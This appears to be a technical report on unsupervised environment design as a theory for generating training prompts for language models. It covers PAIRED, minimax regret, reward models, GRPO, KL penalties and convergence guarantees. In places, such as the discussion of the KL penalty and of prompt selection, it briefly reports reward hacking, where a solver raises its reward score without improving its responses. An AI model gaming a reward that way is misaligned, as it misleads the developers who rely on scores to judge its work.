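# Unsupervised environment design as a theory of prompt generation for language models

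## Choosing training prompts as a problem of designing environments

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an automatic process chooses the environments an agent trains in, adapting its choices to what the agent can currently do. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The policy acts in an environment and collects a numerical reward, and the training algorithm then makes the rewarded actions more probable. Early UED experiments used mazes and simulated robots. Since 2024, researchers have also applied the idea to language models, with prompts as the environments and written responses as the actions. In both settings, someone has to decide what the learner practises on, usually without knowing exactly what it will meet after training.

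### Training a language model on preferences

A newly pretrained language model continues text, so it may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method developers use to turn such a model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps: teach the model to follow instructions, train a second model on human preferences between responses, and optimise the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly.

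OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the standard example. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses gives 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single number.

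That number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives as much probability as possible to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the probability.

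The third step needs no further human labels. The training algorithm draws a prompt x from a fixed set D, the solver (the policy under training) produces one or more responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The solver's objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x))],

where π is the solver, π_base is the model it started from, and both averages run over prompts in D. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence inside it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the solver favours responses that the base model would rarely produce. Developers include the penalty because the reward score is a proxy: a solver that pursues it too hard ends up with responses that score well and read badly. In an experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward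 Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the solver's responses come out ahead.

Algorithms differ in how they compute the update. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, the solver writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response i receives an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

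Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update favours the first two responses. If all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects the solver only through the KL penalty.

In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a checker instead of a reward model. The checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. Training on these pass-or-fail scores is now a separate stage of language model training, alongside preference training. Much of the evidence on which prompts are useful comes from pass-or-fail tasks, and it does not necessarily apply to scores from a reward model.

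### The limits of a fixed prompt set

The 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT's third step came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on a public test page. OpenAI capped the number per customer at 200 and removed near-duplicates. Over 96 per cent of the dataset was in English. The procedure did not check whether a given prompt was still useful to the solver.

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* that training on a fixed set of prompts is inefficient, because prompts differ in how much they contribute and their contribution changes during training. They also argue that a fixed set limits what the solver can learn, since learning stops once the solver does as well as it can on those prompts. Their remedy is eva, a prompt generator built on minimax regret.

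Saturation of this kind is easy to produce in mathematics. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems from the MATH benchmark that a small model had solved in all eight attempts. Plain GRPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. When they had the solver write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of these into each group of eight, the averages reached 31.53 and 41.22. The models could still learn from these problems, but the problems had stopped producing differences in score, which are all that GRPO can use. "Learning stops" is therefore too strong if it means that no method can get anything more from such prompts.

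Prompts that are too hard also contribute no gradient when every sampled response is wrong, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for GRPO and several related algorithms. In a fixed set, the easiest prompts therefore stop being useful as the model improves, while some of the hardest are still too difficult to learn from.

Does a reward model escape this, given that its scores are rarely exactly equal? Not always. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, describes models that grade one translation at a time and frequently award the maximum mark, which erases the differences within a group. Where the scale has no ceiling, ties are less likely, but the GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, so it magnifies small differences whether or not they mean anything. (That last point is a consequence of the formula and not a reported result.)

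Collecting more prompts can fail to improve performance, as it did in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The reward model in that study compares each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 means parity. On prompts with higher scores, the solver engaged more often and more severely in reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the response. The paper's selection method, Pre-PPO, picks prompts with low scores for training. Because the score measures the response against a strong reference, a low score indicates room for improvement, which makes the method closer in spirit to UED than simply choosing difficult prompts would be.

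### Environments with parts left open

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named UED and defined it formally. The definition starts from an underspecified environment, which a developer has fully described except for some free parameters. In the paper's maze experiments, the developer supplies a grid, the rules of movement and a reward for reaching the goal. The free parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. Giving every free parameter a value produces a level, which in these experiments is one particular maze.

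Formally, a complete environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a set of states S, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, a function that determines what the agent observes in each state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that sets the weight of later rewards. The underspecified version adds a set Θ of free parameters and makes the transition function depend on them:

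T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S),

where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The parameters may take a new value at every time step, as when the free parameter is an outside force pushing on a simulated robot. With all the values filled in, a policy π has a return U^θ(π) on level θ, the discounted sum of its rewards there.

The generator is the process that makes the levels. Dennis and colleagues define it as a function Λ : Π → Δ(Θ^T), which takes the solver's policy and returns a distribution over sequences of parameter values, one for each of T time steps. Because Λ depends on the policy, the levels can change as the solver does. A fixed prompt set corresponds to a constant Λ, which returns the same distribution whatever the solver's skill. In most later work, the generator and the solver play against each other, and *DiscoGen* (2026) still describes the field as a two-player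 game between a task-proposing adversary and a task-solving student.

### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

Decision theorists call a choice a decision under ignorance when the chooser can list the possible circumstances but has no probabilities for them. A developer who trains one policy for unknown levels faces such a decision. Ye and colleagues classify the choice of training prompts the same way because the distribution of prompts the solver will face is unknown. Dennis and colleagues match three of the classical rules for such decisions to training methods.

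| Rule | Associated with | Policy it picks | Matching way to make levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation ("insufficient reason") | Laplace | Highest average score when all levels are equally likely | Domain randomisation: draw the parameters at random |
| Maximin | Wald | Highest score on its worst level | Minimax adversary: make levels where the solver scores lowest |
| Minimax regret | Savage | Smallest value of its largest regret | PAIRED: make levels with the largest estimated regret |

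Regret on a level is the best achievable score minus the solver's expected score. The three rules produce visibly different mazes. Random placement scatters the walls and seldom forms a corridor. An adversary rewarded for low solver scores can wall off the goal. A generator rewarded for regret gains nothing by doing this, because the best achievable score is then as low as the solver's and the regret is zero. PAIRED, the algorithm from the 2020 paper, estimates regret by training a second solver, the antagonist, on the same levels.

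The appendix to that paper has a small example, with two policies and two levels, that distinguishes maximin from minimax regret. Each cell gives a policy's score on a level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks policy A because its lowest score is 0, while policy B's is −1. Minimax regret compares how far each policy falls short of the best possible score on each level, which is 100 on level 1 and 0 on level 2. A falls short by 100 on level 1 and by 0 on level 2, and B by 0 and 1. The largest regret is therefore 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret picks B. If a score of 75 or more counts as success, no policy can succeed on level 2, and B succeeds wherever success is possible. A fails on both levels and scores only one point more than B on level 2.

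Uniform randomisation also picks B here, with an average of 49.5 against 0, but it goes wrong in other cases. Suppose policy A scores 75 on each of five levels, and each of five specialists scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Every specialist averages 80, so uniform randomisation picks one of them even though it fails completely on one level. Any other fixed weighting of the levels also favours a specialist over A, because the five specialists' scores average 80 on every level, so at least one specialist must have a weighted average of 80 or more. Minimax regret picks A, because A's regret is 25 on every level, while each specialist's regret is 100 on the level it fails.

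That verdict assumes that the solver must be one of the six listed policies. The following argument is derived from the table and is not a result in the paper. A solver that chooses one of the five specialists at random each time has an expected score of 80 on every level and a largest regret of 20. It therefore ranks above A under minimax regret, even though it fails on each level one time in five. A language model samples its responses, so it can behave like such a mixture, and minimising its largest regret in expected score would not necessarily make it succeed every time.

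The link between rules and generators extends beyond these three. Dennis and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, a ranking of deterministic policies corresponds to some generator exactly when it meets two weak conditions. First, if one policy's worst outcome is better than another's best, the ranking must not place the second policy above the first. Second, policies that are certain to produce the same outcome must rank equally. Almost any sensible rule for choosing policies under ignorance therefore corresponds to some way of generating levels. The proof shows that such a generator exists but does not give an efficient way to find it.

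### From mazes to prompts

The parts of UED have mostly simpler counterparts in preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* already describes a "bandit environment", meaning a task with a single decision. The environment presents a prompt, takes a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat single-turn training in general as a sequential problem with one step and no discounting.

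| In environment design | In preference training |
|---|---|
| Free parameters, such as wall positions | The text of the prompt |
| Level: one complete environment | One prompt together with the rule that scores responses to it |
| Solver: a policy that usually starts from random behaviour | A pretrained language model, held near its starting point by the KL penalty |
| Action: one move | One whole response |
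| Return: the discounted sum of rewards | The reward score of the response |
| Episode of many steps | One response, after which the episode ends |
| Transition function | None, since the response does not determine the next prompt |
| Generator: a process that sets the parameters | A process that writes or rewrites prompts |

A level includes the scoring rule because the prompt alone may not determine what counts as a good response. The prompt is enough to identify the level when one reward model scores all responses. But if each task has its own answer key or grading instructions, two levels can have the same prompt and reward different responses, and the solver cannot tell them apart.

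The mapping is inexact in two places, and one is the set of levels. In the maze, the designer's choice of parameters settles in advance what a level can be. The grid has 169 free tiles, and every arrangement of agent, goal and walls is a maze, even if some have no solution. With text, a string of words can be a good question, an ambiguous one, a question with a false premise, or nonsense, and the environment has no rule for telling them apart. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between the small, fixed design spaces of classical UED and the unbounded space open to a language model. Their generator writes environments as computer programs, so one can at least check automatically that they run, but there is no comparable test for an ordinary prompt.

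This matters to any worst-case rule because the worst case depends on what is in the set. If the two-by-two table gains a third level on which policy A scores 200 and policy B scores 0, the largest regrets become 100 for A and 200 for B, and minimax regret switches to A. (This is again a derivation.) The switch occurs whether the added level is a good prompt or an absurd one that the reward model happens to score.

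Even in mazes, the way levels were described had a large effect. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that worked through the grid tile by tile and could fill any number of tiles, while the standard version placed at most 50 walls. Solvers trained with the tile-by-tile generator solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the standard version. The suggested explanation is that an untrained tile-by-tile generator produces mostly impossible mazes, from which neither the solver nor the generator learns anything. A pretrained language model starts from a better position because most of what it writes is at least readable, but readable prompts can still be impossible to answer well.

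The analogy with environment design is also loose when it comes to the score. A maze comes with a clear reward for reaching the goal, whereas a reward model learns its scores from people who disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another in about 73 per cent of comparisons. The reward model makes mistakes, and a generator can make this problem worse by seeking out the prompts where they occur. A second problem would remain even if the model predicted every comparison perfectly. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. One can add any constant to all the scores on a single prompt, and the reward model fits the data equally well.

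This affects the three rules differently. Adding 2 points to both scores on level 2 of the two-by-two table gives policy A scores of 0 and 2 and policy B scores of 100 and 1, so maximin switches from A to B. The regrets are unchanged because the constant cancels in the subtraction, and uniform randomisation is unaffected because both averages rise by the same amount. Maximin over prompts therefore depends on a quantity that preference data do not determine. A similar problem arises in practice. Pre-PPO normalises reward scores within each subject area before it selects prompts, because the distributions of scores differ between areas.

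Regret is therefore a natural quantity to take from mazes to prompts, but being unaffected by a change of constant is only a modest reason to use it. It remains open which of UED's guarantees and known failures still hold when the levels are pieces of text and a trained model gives the score. The answer may differ for the game between solver and generator, the replay of earlier levels, the writing of new prompts, the estimate of regret, the reward model, and the worst-case objective.

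## What the minimax-regret guarantee says and when it holds for prompts

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) aims to train a solver with minimax regret, using the antagonist's score in place of the best achievable score. Dennis and colleagues prove that a solver with minimax regret succeeds wherever success is possible, and that PAIRED's game produces such a solver if it reaches a suitable equilibrium. Both results depend on conditions, some of which prompts meet more easily than mazes do and others of which prompts barely meet.

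### How PAIRED works

The generator, the antagonist and the solver (which the paper calls the protagonist) all start from random behaviour. One round of training has four steps.

1. The generator sets the free parameters and so builds a level.
2. The solver and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average score.
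4. Reinforcement learning updates all three players. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the solver receives its negative.

Formally, regret is the expected return of the antagonist π_A minus that of the solver π_S, or U^θ(π_A) − U^θ(π_S). Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best episode instead of its average because this reduces noise and rewards the generator more accurately for levels that are difficult but solvable.

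The solver cannot affect the antagonist's score, so in principle minimising regret is equivalent to maximising its own score. In practice, however, agents trained on the ordinary maze reward learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on regret, perhaps because the other agent's varying performance makes regret a noisy signal. The generator always trains on regret.

The generator is rewarded only when the antagonist does better than the solver, so it gets nothing for a maze with a walled-off goal, where both agents score 0, or for one that both solve equally well. Among the levels that the solver fails, the easiest ones give the largest reward. An agent that reaches the goal after M of the T allowed steps scores 1 − 0.9(M/T). With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist scores 0.91 for a goal 25 steps away and 0.55 for one 125 steps away. If the solver reaches neither, the nearer goal gives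 the larger regret. Once the solver has learned to reach it, the regret there shrinks and the generator has to find a harder level.

### Results in unfamiliar mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested trained solvers on mazes that a person had designed to be difficult. In Labyrinth, solvers trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for maximin training and 0 per cent for training on random levels. In Maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. Each figure combines five training runs with different random seeds and ten trials per run, so one run that always succeeded would contribute 20 percentage points. The experimenters chose the training settings using validation levels that included a different maze and a different labyrinth. They tuned the maximin baseline in the same way, so this does not explain its lower scores, but the test mazes somewhat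 resembled the levels used for tuning.

In a second experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the experimenters lifted a limit on the adversary's strength, the maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

These experiments support regret as a better target than the lowest score, but they are weaker evidence for PAIRED's way of pursuing it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that replay methods, which pick promising levels from a stock of random ones, overtook PAIRED's maze results well before 250 million training steps, while PAIRED had used 3 billion. The experiments also do not show that PAIRED found a solver with minimax regret. Its solvers failed 60 per cent of the trials in Labyrinth and 82 per cent of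 those in Maze, although both can be solved.

### Success wherever success is possible

The first theorem concerns the minimax-regret rule alone and involves no training. Suppose every achievable score is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and let C = S_min − F_max be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem requires C to be positive and larger than the spread within each class:

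S_max − S_min < C and F_max − F_min < C.

The guarantee also requires that a single policy can succeed on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all those levels.

The proof starts with a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On a solvable level, this policy and the best policy for that level both score in the success range, so their scores differ by less than C. On an unsolvable level, both score in the failure range, so their scores again differ by less than C. The first policy's largest regret is therefore below C. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot minimize the largest regret.

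The gap condition prevents differences in quality among successes from outweighing the difference between success and failure. The formula above shows that the reward in the paper's mazes violates this condition. Successes score from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. Suppose only two policies are available. The first reaches every goal, but on one short level it takes a long route and scores 0.15 where 0.95 was possible, a regret of 0.80. The second takes the direct route on that level but never reaches the goal on a long level where the best possible score is 0.40. Its largest regret is 0.40, so minimax regret selects it over the policy that always succeeds. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal would meet the condition, and so would the existing reward if every success took less than about 55 per cent of the allowed steps.

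### Minimax regret at equilibrium

The second theorem connects the rule to PAIRED. It says that the solver has minimax regret if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and the generator jointly best-respond to the solver. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The joint best response means that the antagonist and the generator could not raise the regret even by changing both their strategies together.

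To prove this, Dennis and colleagues merge the antagonist and the generator into a single player, whose strategy is a policy together with a level. This player receives the regret and the solver receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum. For two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem implies that a player's equilibrium strategy minimizes the worst loss the opponent can inflict. The solver's loss is its regret, so its equilibrium strategy minimizes its largest regret over all levels and all antagonists, which is the definition of a minimax-regret strategy.

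An example constructed for this report shows why the joint condition is necessary. Suppose the solver and the antagonist both stand still in every maze, and the generator builds only mazes with walled-off goals. Neither the solver nor the antagonist can gain by learning to navigate, because no policy scores on those levels. The generator cannot gain by building a solvable maze, because the antagonist would stand still there too. This is a Nash equilibrium in which no player has learned anything. The generator and antagonist could raise the regret by changing together, with the generator opening a path to the goal and the antagonist learning to follow it, so the theorem's joint condition rules this case out.

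Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that, at equilibrium, the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The solver could always copy the antagonist, so the regret at equilibrium cannot be positive. The generator has chosen the level with the highest regret, so the regret cannot be positive on any other level either. The usefulness of this result depends on the antagonist, since it holds even if both agents stand still and score 0.

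This suggests training a stronger antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried a population of agents, and also a pair in which the better performer served as the antagonist. Both variants did worse than standard PAIRED. This may be because neither gives the generator one fixed antagonist to coordinate with, but both also change how the algorithm estimates regret, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

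### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Both theorems describe a solution but do not show that training reaches it. Dennis and colleagues note that learning among several agents may not converge, and Jiang and colleagues note the same limitation in their guarantees for replay.

Non-convergence can occur even in games simpler than a maze. In a standard toy game, the solver chooses a number s to minimise the product s·g, and the generator chooses g to maximise it. The only equilibrium is s = g = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, they move from (s, g) to (s − ηg, g + ηs). The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the players spiral outwards.

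PAIRED is harder to analyse than this because its players are neural networks. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the regret is then neither convex in the solver's parameters nor concave in the generator's. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply, and they consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely.

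They prove convergence for a modified game. Instead of a neural generator, it has a fixed list of N levels and a vector y that gives each level a probability. If x stands for the solver's parameters and s_i(x) for its regret on level i, the objective is

min over x, max over y: Σ y_i s_i(x) + α H(y), where H(y) = −Σ y_i log y_i.

The entropy H(y) is largest when all levels are equally likely, so the added term keeps the generator from putting all its weight on a single level. It also makes the objective strongly concave in y, which means that there is exactly one best response to each solver, and gradient steps approach it reliably. The solver takes much smaller steps than the generator, so the level probabilities can keep up as the solver changes. The toy game shows the effect. If the objective becomes s·g − (α/2)g², the players spiral inwards for any solver step smaller than α, provided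 the generator's steps are not too large. (This follows from the eigenvalues of the update.)

The assumptions are fairly technical:

- The number of levels and the episode length are finite, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The solver gives every action at least some minimum probability ζ, and its policy changes smoothly with its parameters.
- The generator gives every level at least some minimum probability ξ.

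Under these assumptions, Monette and colleagues show that the algorithm finds an ε-stationary solver, one for which the gradient of the worst-case objective max_y f(x, y) is shorter than ε. The number of iterations is of the order of

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴),

where Δ measures how far the initial solver is from the optimum and ℓ is a bound on how quickly the gradients can change.

The earlier theory lacked a convergence result of this kind, but this one does not establish the condition that the second theorem requires. Small changes to a stationary solver cannot noticeably reduce its worst-case objective, but a very different solver might have a much smaller maximum regret. The theorem also concerns the best solver that appears during training, which may not be the last one. It covers only scores that keep the game zero-sum, such as regret or the negative return, so it does not cover learnability,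 which is p(1−p) for a solver with success rate p.

Monette and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm that replaces the fixed list with a changing one and updates the solver by a different rule, so the theorem does not strictly apply. This version beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. On one of those two, XLand-Minigrid, it did so only when the generator chose levels by learnability. In the plain maze benchmark, where the experimenters could compute regret exactly, the regret version did clearly best on the hardest solvable levels. The experiments therefore show some benefit from the new formulation, but not that the benefit comes from the convergence guarantee.

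### Pass-or-fail tasks and reward scores

A checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one satisfies the gap condition of the first theorem, since the spread within each class is zero and the gap between the classes is 1. The condition can also hold with secondary rewards. If brevity earns up to 0.2 extra whether or not the answer is correct, successes score between 1 and 1.2 and failures between 0 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.8, four times the spread within each class.

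Language models sample their responses, so an expected score can fall between the two classes. The theorem as stated does not cover this case, but its proof extends to a weaker result. Let f be the probability that the solver fails on a solvable prompt. Each failure scores at least C below the best response, so the regret on that prompt is at least f·C. If some solver's largest regret is ρ, a minimax-regret solver's largest regret is at most ρ, so its f is at most ρ/C. If scores are purely pass-or-fail and some solver always passes, ρ is 0 and a minimax-regret solver never fails. In the brevity example, a solver that is always correct but never brief has ρ = 0.2, and the bound allows a minimax-regret solver to fail up to a quarter of the time.

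Reward models generally do not meet the condition because their scores form a continuum. Wherever one draws the line between success and failure, some responses score just above it and others just below it, so the gap is close to zero. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores does not cause this problem, because the proof compares scores only within a level and the line could sit at a different height for every prompt.

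PAIRED's protection against unsolvable levels does not carry over automatically to prompts, because a reward model may score some failures above others. In a maze with no solution, all policies score 0, so regret is 0 and the generator gets no reward. But when a prompt has no good answer, a reward model may still score a polite refusal 2 points above a rambling guess. A solver that rambles then has a regret of 2, so the generator can be rewarded for producing such prompts.

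A developer can restore the gap by converting scores into passes and fails, for instance by counting a response as a pass if the reward model scores it above a reference answer. The guarantee then applies to passing this comparison, including any errors the reward model makes.

The theorem's other premise, a solver that succeeds wherever success is possible, depends on what "possible" means. A mathematics problem may have a correct answer that a small model has almost no chance of producing. If regret is measured against the best response that exists, one such problem raises every available solver's maximum regret to about 1, so minimax regret cannot distinguish between them. If regret is measured against the best available solver instead, that problem produces almost no regret and minimax regret can distinguish between solvers again, but calculating it requires knowing what the best available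 solver can do.

### When the solver sees the whole prompt

In the maze experiments, an agent sees only a five-by-five patch of tiles, so two mazes can look the same for many steps while requiring different turns. A language model sees the entire prompt before it writes anything. Suppose the prompt determines the score of every response, and the solver can pair each prompt with any distribution over responses. The solver can then give the best response to every prompt, which makes its regret zero on all of them. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a solver attains it exactly when it is optimal on every prompt. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note the same consequence for any environment in which one policy can be optimal on all levels.

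Ordinary training has the same optimum under these conditions. For any distribution D that gives every prompt a positive probability, the average regret Σ D(x)·Regret(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if the regret is zero on every prompt. A uniform distribution, a distribution copied from user traffic and an adversarial one therefore all lead to the same solver if each covers every prompt and training continues to the optimum.

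Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) give the general argument in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If the agent's observations so far identify the level, and two distributions cover the same levels, the optimal policy is the same under both. Their example of observations that don't identify the level is a self-driving car that cannot see ice on the road, so its best speed depends on how common ice is. If training over-represents icy roads, the car learns to drive slowly in fair weather. A prompt can also leave out something that matters, such as what the user intends, and the choice of distribution then affects even the optimal solver.

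A fixed prompt set does not have full support. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts leave out almost every possible text, so a solver could be optimal on all of them and behave badly elsewhere. Such a solver could not be part of an equilibrium in the adversarial game, because the generator would gain by switching to a prompt where the solver does badly. When the prompt is fully visible and the solver is unrestricted, minimax regret can therefore improve the final result only by broadening coverage.

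Actual training stops before the optimum, so the bound on a prompt's regret depends on how often the prompt appears in training. If the average regret under D is δ, the regret on prompt x can be as large as δ/D(x), because the other prompts might contribute nothing. Suppose δ is 0.01 and scores run from 0 to 1. A prompt that makes up a tenth of the training data has regret of at most 0.1. If it makes up only a millionth, the bound is 10,000, which is no constraint because regret can't exceed 1. Two distributions with the same optimum can therefore produce very different solvers after the same amount of training.

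Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a model that passes a share p of one kind of prompt can pass only a share 1 − p of another, while a specialist in either kind could pass all prompts of that kind. If the first kind makes up 60 per cent of the training prompts, maximising the average score gives p = 1, with regrets of 0 and 1. Minimax regret gives p = 0.5, with a regret of 0.5 on each kind. Which is better depends on what users will ask and how bad it is to fail one group of them completely.

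The third reason the distribution matters is generalisation. Learning from one prompt changes a neural network's responses to others. Otherwise, training on a tiny fraction of all possible prompts would be pointless. The two theorems do not address which prompts transfer best. Large regret on a level means that a better score is achievable there, but Monette and colleagues observe that the level may still be a poor one to learn from. So when prompts are fully visible, the case for choosing them by regret depends mainly on whether doing so speeds up learning and improves coverage, which can be determined only by experiment.

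### Adding the KL penalty

The argument so far has ignored the KL penalty. With it, the solver's objective on a single prompt x is

J_x(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

If the generator's reward is ordinary regret, which leaves out the penalty, the game is no longer zero-sum. The solver can sometimes gain by moving closer to the base model and accepting a lower reward score. The lower score raises ordinary regret, so the generator gains from the same change, and the proof of the second theorem no longer works. One can repair this by including the penalty in the definition of regret:

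Regret_β(x, π) = max over π′ of J_x(π′) − J_x(π).

The maximum does not depend on the solver's current policy, so any increase in the solver's objective reduces this regret by the same amount.

This regret has a simple form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known result that the best response distribution under the penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

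where Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal solver thus takes the base model's distribution and shifts probability towards responses with high scores. A small β produces a strong shift. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of this distribution:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

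The remaining steps derive the regret. Substitute this expression for r into J_x(π), and write the KL penalty as the average of β log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the solver's responses. The base model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the maximum of J_x is β log Z(x). Subtracting J_x(π) from this maximum gives

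Regret_β(x, π) = β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The regret is β times the KL divergence from the solver to the prompt's optimal response distribution. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure regret against the same optimal distribution in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, and stress that this differs from the usual comparison with a policy that always takes the best action.

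Some properties of ordinary regret still hold. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt changes Z(x) but not π*, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, so the regret stays the same. An unrestricted solver can match π* on each prompt separately, so the minimax regret is zero and every full-support distribution has the same optimum.

However, zero regret no longer implies success. This is easy to calculate from the identity when scores are pass-or-fail. The table below uses β = 0.1 and takes the base model as the solver, as at the start of training.

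| Base model's pass rate | Pass rate of the optimal solver π* | Ordinary regret | Regret with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

On the hardest prompt, the optimal solver passes only 2.2 per cent of the time, because passing more often would increase the divergence penalty by more than it would increase the reward. A solver could have zero penalised regret on every prompt and still fail this one almost always, so the first theorem's success guarantee does not hold in general once the penalty is added. With β = 0.01, the optimal solver would pass even this prompt nearly every time.

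The two definitions also lead the generator to choose different prompts. Ordinary regret is largest where the base model never passes but a correct answer exists. Penalised regret is largest at a pass rate close to β, here about 10 per cent, and is close to zero on prompts the base model almost never passes. A generator that maximises penalised regret would therefore avoid prompts that are too hard without a separate filter, but only where the base model's pass rate is a fair indication of what the solver can learn.

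Penalised regret also counts a loss of variety. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses and the base model gives each half the time. A solver that always gives the first has no ordinary regret, but its penalised regret is β log 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1. This is desirable if the developer wants varied responses, but not if they included the penalty only to limit reward hacking.

Practical algorithms may not follow either definition of regret. GRPO, for example, magnifies small differences in score, so its updates do not weight prompts relative to one another as either definition would.

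### The size of the set of prompts

Beukman and colleagues restrict their proofs to finite environments, where a Nash equilibrium is certain to exist. Prompts of limited length also form a finite set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. An equilibrium exists in principle for a set this large, but no procedure could list all the prompts.

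The convergence theorem depends on such a list. The algorithm computes a score for every level before each update. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, that means writing and scoring 80,000 responses per update, which is expensive but conceivable. The bound on training time also becomes worse as the list grows. Since every level must keep a probability of at least ξ, and probabilities add up to 1, ξ is at most 1/N. The constant ℓ includes the term α/ξ, which is then at least αN. The number of iterations grows with ℓ³, so once this term dominates, doubling the list multiplies the bound by at least eight. (This and the next two calculations are derived from the theorem's formulas.)

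The entropy term makes the proof possible, but it also makes the generator's objective a less exact measure of worst-case regret. If we ignore the minimum probability ξ, the largest value the generator can reach is α log Σ exp(s_i/α), which may exceed the largest single regret by as much as α log N. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 prompts, the excess can be 0.92, almost the whole range of a pass-or-fail score. A smaller α reduces this excess but increases the iteration bound, which has α in its denominators.

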